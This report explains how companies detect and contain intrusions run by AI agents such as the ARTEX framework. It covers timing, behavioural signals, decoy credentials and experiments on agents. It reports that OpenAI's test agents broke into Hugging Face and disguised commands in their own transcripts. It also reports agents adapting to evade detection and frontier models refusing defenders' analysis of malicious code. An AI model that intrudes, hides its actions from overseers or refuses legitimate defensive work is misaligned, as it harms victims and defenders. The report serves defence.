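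Britain's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (January 2025), which the government developed with the NCSC, is more practical. Under its 13 principles, organisations should keep track of their models and data, secure their suppliers and be able to restore a known good state. A forty-person organisation could turn much of it into a checklist. The code covers a model's whole life, from design to disposal, so exposed tools and stolen keys are only a small part of it.

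MITRE ATLAS, a counterpart to ATT&CK, catalogues attacks on AI systems and links them to possible defences. OWASP, a software-security non-profit, publishes a top ten of risks for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition ranks prompt injection first and also covers supply chains, poisoned data and models, and weaknesses in vector databases. Experts compile the ranking, so it isn't a count of attacks. ATLAS is more useful for describing what an attacker did, while the OWASP list helps developers decide what to check before they release an application.

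The 93 threats to machine-learning systems collected in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) give a rough idea of how much of this field rests on recorded incidents. Of these, 26 came from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers, so at least 59 percent came from research. The true share may be higher, because some ATLAS cases are demonstrations by researchers. A language model did much of the sorting, which adds some uncertainty.

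The advice about exposed tools is the best supported. Sysdig, Wiz, VulnCheck and Microsoft all recorded attackers entering AI tools through the internet, and several of those attackers immediately sought the keys. All four companies sell security products, but their advice to take a tool offline or limit a key costs little and doesn't require their products. The advice to limit outgoing connections and access to the container software is also based on observed attacks, although nobody has published a comparison of companies with and without these measures.

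The advice to keep offline copies of models has less support from incidents, since no named company is known to have lost its models to ENCFORGE. It is still sound, because ransomware has destroyed other kinds of files for decades and can destroy model files in the same way. The case for signing training data and checking for altered embeddings rests mostly on judgement about what attackers might do next. A small company could reasonably leave both measures until it has dealt with its exposed tools and backups.

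## Detecting and stopping an intrusion run by an agent

A company that limits its keys and takes its AI tools off the internet may still have overlooked a server or a password. If an attacker uses one to get in, the company has to notice and cut off the intruder before the attack does much damage, and an agent can leave very little time to do that.

### How much time a company has

Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* cites timings from Google's incident responders. One attacker needed about four hours to turn a compromised account into extensive access to the victim's systems, though in one case this took 15 minutes. The FBI's figure of under three hours for some ARTEX intrusions is similar to the four-hour figure.

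People respond to an intrusion in several steps, and each takes time. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) quotes Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems, who points out that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour. If it did, a company facing the four-hour attack would have three hours for everything else. That is enough if analysts are on duty, but not if the attack starts at two on a Sunday morning and nobody reads the alert until Monday. In the 15-minute case, the company would act too late even if an analyst understood the alert at once.

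| Step | What happens | Who or what should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Security software notices unusual activity | Software |
| Triage | Someone works out whether it is an attack | Software for unmistakable signs, an analyst for the rest |
| Decision | Someone weighs the threat against the cost of stopping a system | A person, in advance wherever possible |
| Isolation | The company disconnects the machine and cancels its keys | Software |

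The decision to contain an intrusion is the hardest step to speed up, so companies should make it before an attack. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) recommends naming people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions". Software can carry out some of these actions without waiting for a person. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the FBI wants automatic containment but human approval for payments. This division is sensible because a company can reconnect a computer in minutes but may never recover a payment.

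Automatic isolation is riskier for some systems than for others. The imaginary oven company could let software shut down its website assistant at night, because customers can telephone in the morning, but a hospital could not let software shut down its patient records system.

### Signals that defenders report

On December 5, 2026, the FBI published *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a notice on recognising these attacks. The signs it lists include fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered credentials. The notice uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because an executive order requires the term, as Skinner explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).

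Bursts of activity are the easiest sign to measure. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* reports more than 270 commands in an hour, or about one every 13 seconds. In the Google cases that Tracebit cites, one agent produced 240 log entries while trying to turn access to a database into control of the database's server. Another listed more than 110,000 entries in a company's directory of users and computers. A third emailed over 1,300 employees through an application's notification feature, which hardly any company would have a rule to detect.

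The way an intruder handles errors is better evidence of an agent than a burst of activity, since simple scanning scripts are even faster than agents. An agent changes a failed request to fit the error message, as the one in the JADEPUFFER attack did when it repaired its login.

Some attackers' code contains plain-language commentary, which suggests a model wrote the code but not that an agent ran it. Frameworks leave more specific traces. Huntress found leaked identifiers in ARTEX intrusions, and the FBI reports that the word "artex" may appear in file names or in the label a program sends to a website to identify itself.

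Whether the intruder is an agent matters more to investigators than to defenders. McKerchar, in *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, an article from the security company Sophos, argues that an attacker's being an agent makes "surprisingly little" difference to defenders. For example, they have to respond urgently to a stolen administrator password whether a person or an agent is using it.

### Why behaviour is a steadier signal than a fingerprint

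Much security software recognises malicious files by their checksums. This works well against malware like WannaCry, but an agent can write a new program for each victim, so the checksum from one attack may never appear again. An attacker can also remove the word "artex" with a small edit.

Internet addresses also go out of date. Constantin counts 102 in the FBI's notice, but the FBI warns that cloud companies may since have reassigned some to harmless customers, and advises checking an address before blocking it.

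Attackers can change the program they use more easily than the steps they have to take, which are to find valuable data, get permission to read it and copy it out. Vehent (2026), in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, summarises Korean reports on the bank breaches, in which attackers replaced one business identifier with another to find valid records, then repeated the queries in bulk. One such query could look like a customer checking an account, but thousands in a row from one visitor would not. The banks could also have stopped the first query by checking whether the visitor was entitled to see that record.

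A legitimate security test can produce the same behaviour, and attackers take advantage of this by using misleading labels. The FBI has seen labels that contain words such as "authorized" and "security-scan". A company should ignore the label and compare the activity with the agreed dates, addresses and targets of its own tests. If nothing matches, it should call the testers.

AI hacking tools leave traces, but attackers who use them can still blend in, according to Amazon executives cited in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A company's own AI use makes these attackers harder to detect. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that AI-related security alerts rose by 685 percent between February and June 2026. Only 5.8 percent of them were genuine risks, so there were about 16 false alarms for each real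 one. Isolating a machine automatically after every alert would have done far more harm than good.

Vehent recommends combining several signals. Suppose one in 100 of the oven company's ordinary sessions includes a burst of requests, and one in 200 uses a key on a machine where nobody has used it before. If the two events were unrelated, only one ordinary session in 20,000 would have both, and the company could safely isolate a machine whenever it saw both. But an engineer who moves the assistant to a new server might cause both within a minute, so the company would have to suspend the rule during such work.

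### Evidence that ordinary defences work

McKerchar's main example of a noisy agent attack is the break-in at Hugging Face by a group of OpenAI's test agents. According to McKerchar, existing detections caught it, which supports the view that companies don't need an entirely new kind of alarm for agents. But Hugging Face noticed the agents only after they had gained administrator access, so the alarms did not prevent a serious break-in.

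Agents may be noisy because, as McKerchar points out, models have no public collection of stealth methods to learn from, and training on coding tasks doesn't reward them for going unnoticed. That could change if somebody trained a model to be quiet. OpenAI's agents had already found a way to disguise some commands in their own transcripts.

Attackers also choose to accept the noise. Google has remarked that current frameworks trade stealth for speed, which suits many criminals. Google's *the evolving role of the red team* argues that ransomware groups and people who sell access to networks care most about volume, so a slight loss of precision matters little to them. It would matter more to a spy who wants to read a ministry's email for a year without setting off an alarm.

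The clearest official evidence comes from the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). It reports that ARTEX users tried to move to domain controllers, the servers that manage accounts on a Windows network, and that security software on the machines blocked them. Huntress' *Reflecting on AI in 2025* describes an intruder who guessed a remote-access password and ran a credential-stealing script that looked AI-generated. Huntress cut off the session before the intruder got further. The intruder may have used AI only to write the script, so the case is weaker evidence about agents.

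The FBI, Anthropic and McKerchar all describe attackers whose agents adapted to detection, for example by looking for unprotected machines or reworking tools that security products had recognised.

Defenders can only describe the agents they noticed, so published cases probably make agents seem noisier than they are. CISA reports "numerous" incidents involving these frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. It attributes none of them to new techniques, so ordinary defences must have been missing or have failed at some of those organisations.

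### Decoys and false credentials

A false credential is one of the easiest alarms for a company to set. The oven company could add a key to Langflow's settings that appears to open a customer database but opens nothing. Langflow doesn't use the key and employees have no reason to, so anyone who tries it is very probably an intruder. Agents are especially likely to set off this alarm because they tend to search widely and try what they find.

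Tracebit, which sells decoys, tested them against AI agents in a copy of a company's Amazon cloud environment. It gave the agents a foothold with limited permissions and used AntiFox, a modified version of ARTEX, to run them on six models. It planted nine traps, including a false security report that described vulnerable systems as decoys. It recorded when each agent first touched a decoy and whether the agent reached a goal such as protected data.

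| Model | Median time to first decoy | Runs that reached a goal | Median time to the goal in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 min 31 s | 1 of 10 | 12 min 22 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 min 46 s | 2 of 10 | 19 min 10 s |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 min 43 s | 5 of 9 | 48 min 18 s |
| Kimi K3 | 3 min 54 s | 1 of 10 | 34 min 4 s |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 min 6 s | 2 of 10 | 39 min 13 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 min 36 s | 0 of 10 | None |

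Agents touched a decoy in all 59 runs with traps. They reached a goal in only 11 of those runs, compared with 58 of 60 runs without traps, so the traps also seem to have misled or delayed them. If the company had needed Roth's full hour to decide, it would have acted too late in most of the runs where the agent reached a goal. An automatic response when the agent touched its first decoy would usually have come well before it reached a goal.

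The results are probably better than a real company could expect. Tracebit designed both the environment and the traps, and there were no employees who might have touched a decoy by accident. Operators can also warn their agents about traps, but this might not help much. An agent that distrusts every key it finds will also pass up real ones, which is the behavior Tracebit's false report relied on.

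### Automatic isolation and revocation of keys

When someone uses a false key, software can immediately isolate the machine the request came from. It should also revoke every real key stored on that machine, since the intruder has probably copied them and could use them from another computer. Revoking the keys without isolating the machine would leave the intruder inside.

Revoking keys is simple in principle, but companies often don't know what will stop working when they do it. The oven company could find out by replacing all of Langflow's keys on a quiet evening. It would then have a tested procedure that software could run during an attack.

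Isolating a computer is usually better than switching it off, because its memory may contain the intruder's programs and keys, which are lost when the power goes off. CISA advises teams to practise quickly saving memory, disk copies and logs. It also recommends sending logs to a separate system, where an intruder can't easily delete them.

### Defenders' own agents

Software can isolate a machine in seconds, but finding out what an agent did there may take people days. Hugging Face had thousands of actions to examine after the weekend break-in of July 2026. The company "detected and dissected" the intrusion largely with its own AI, according to a statement quoted in *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026).

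McKerchar writes that during the investigation Hugging Face struggled to use Western frontier models because their safeguards blocked analysis of the malicious code, so the responders switched to an open model. A request to analyse an attack may look the same whether the person wants to understand the attack or repeat it. Companies would do well to find out before an emergency which models will help with this work.

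Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Moyo that the incident showed the need for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His company distributes open models, so this is also an argument for its business, but the difficulty with the safeguards is a good reason to take the argument seriously.

Defenders still need people to check the results. Hugging Face, for example, seems to have misread the agents' main purpose in its investigation. According to Huntress' *Codex Red*, the company's analysts use AI tools to connect evidence faster, but experienced colleagues review the results and take responsibility for every verdict. Human review matters most before an agent does something hard to undo. An agent that can disconnect any server is dangerous if it makes a mistake or an attacker manipulates it.

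CyberScoop reports that, under its cyber strategy, the FBI plans to use AI to analyse malware and decide which victims to notify first, and to use agents to help with defence and with disrupting attackers.

### What AI companies can do

The company running the AI model an attacker uses can sometimes stop an attack before the victim notices it, because it can see the attacker's instructions. It can automatically check requests for signs of an intrusion, refuse some of them and close the account. Anthropic says it disrupted every operation described in its September 2026 report, used the findings to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. Sharing matters because an attacker whose account is closed can open another or switch to a competitor's model.

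AI companies can also restrict access to their most capable models, for example by checking who a customer is before allowing security work. Anthropic says safeguards on its Fable and Mythos models greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber tasks. Restrictions that are too broad hinder defenders, as Hugging Face discovered. Checking customers in advance would let AI companies give security teams fuller access, but a small firm is unlikely to apply until it has been attacked.

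None of this works on an open model that the attacker runs privately, and Vehent argues that closing accounts is no longer effective against such attackers. But many attackers who use open models pay the developer or a hosting company to run them, and that company could still close their accounts.

Stolen keys are a different problem, because the requests appear to come from a legitimate customer. Anthropic describes one key that suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, which they compromised. The AI company can revoke a stolen key once somebody notices the theft. The customer may be better placed to notice, since someone who knows its normal usage would find an unexpected bill or requests in the middle of the night strange.

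### Whether AI favours the attacker or the defender

Roth makes a strong case that AI favours attackers. Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else faced little more than automated scans. Agents can now search an ordinary company's systems just as closely, including its old web pages, forgotten servers and code history. Zorz reports that Roth's answer is "defensive minimalism", which means removing everything that attackers can reach and employees don't need.

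A new detection used to force attackers to spend time rebuilding their tools. Anthropic worries that capable attackers could now do this faster than defenders produce detections, "at least in theory". Cisco Talos warns that agents may work too quickly for people to identify, assess and disrupt an attack, though it also expects AI to make defenders faster.

McKerchar is more optimistic and argues that decades-old methods still work well: blocking common ways of exploiting flaws, protecting accounts and reducing what attackers can reach. Huntress similarly describes AI-assisted attacks as faster, noisier versions of existing ones, and says AI can't make up for an attacker's lack of skill. That last claim may be too strong, given that the French-speaking activist got into at least 14 organisations with Claude's help.

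In *Sophos CEO On Why The Push To Prevent AI Attacks* (Alspach, 2026), Joe Levy, the chief executive of Sophos, says that the rush to update and harden systems against AI attacks may have contributed to the large technology outages of November 2026. According to Skinner, officials attributed most of the outages that affected Microsoft and federal agencies to technical problems, which is compatible with Levy's explanation but doesn't confirm it.

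AI probably favours attackers for now when they are looking for a way into a network. They can try thousands of organisations and need only a few to have missed an update, while each organisation has to patch its own systems. Once an agent is inside, a prepared defender has more of an advantage, because the defender knows which credentials are decoys and which machines should never contact each other, and the agent has to find out by trying.
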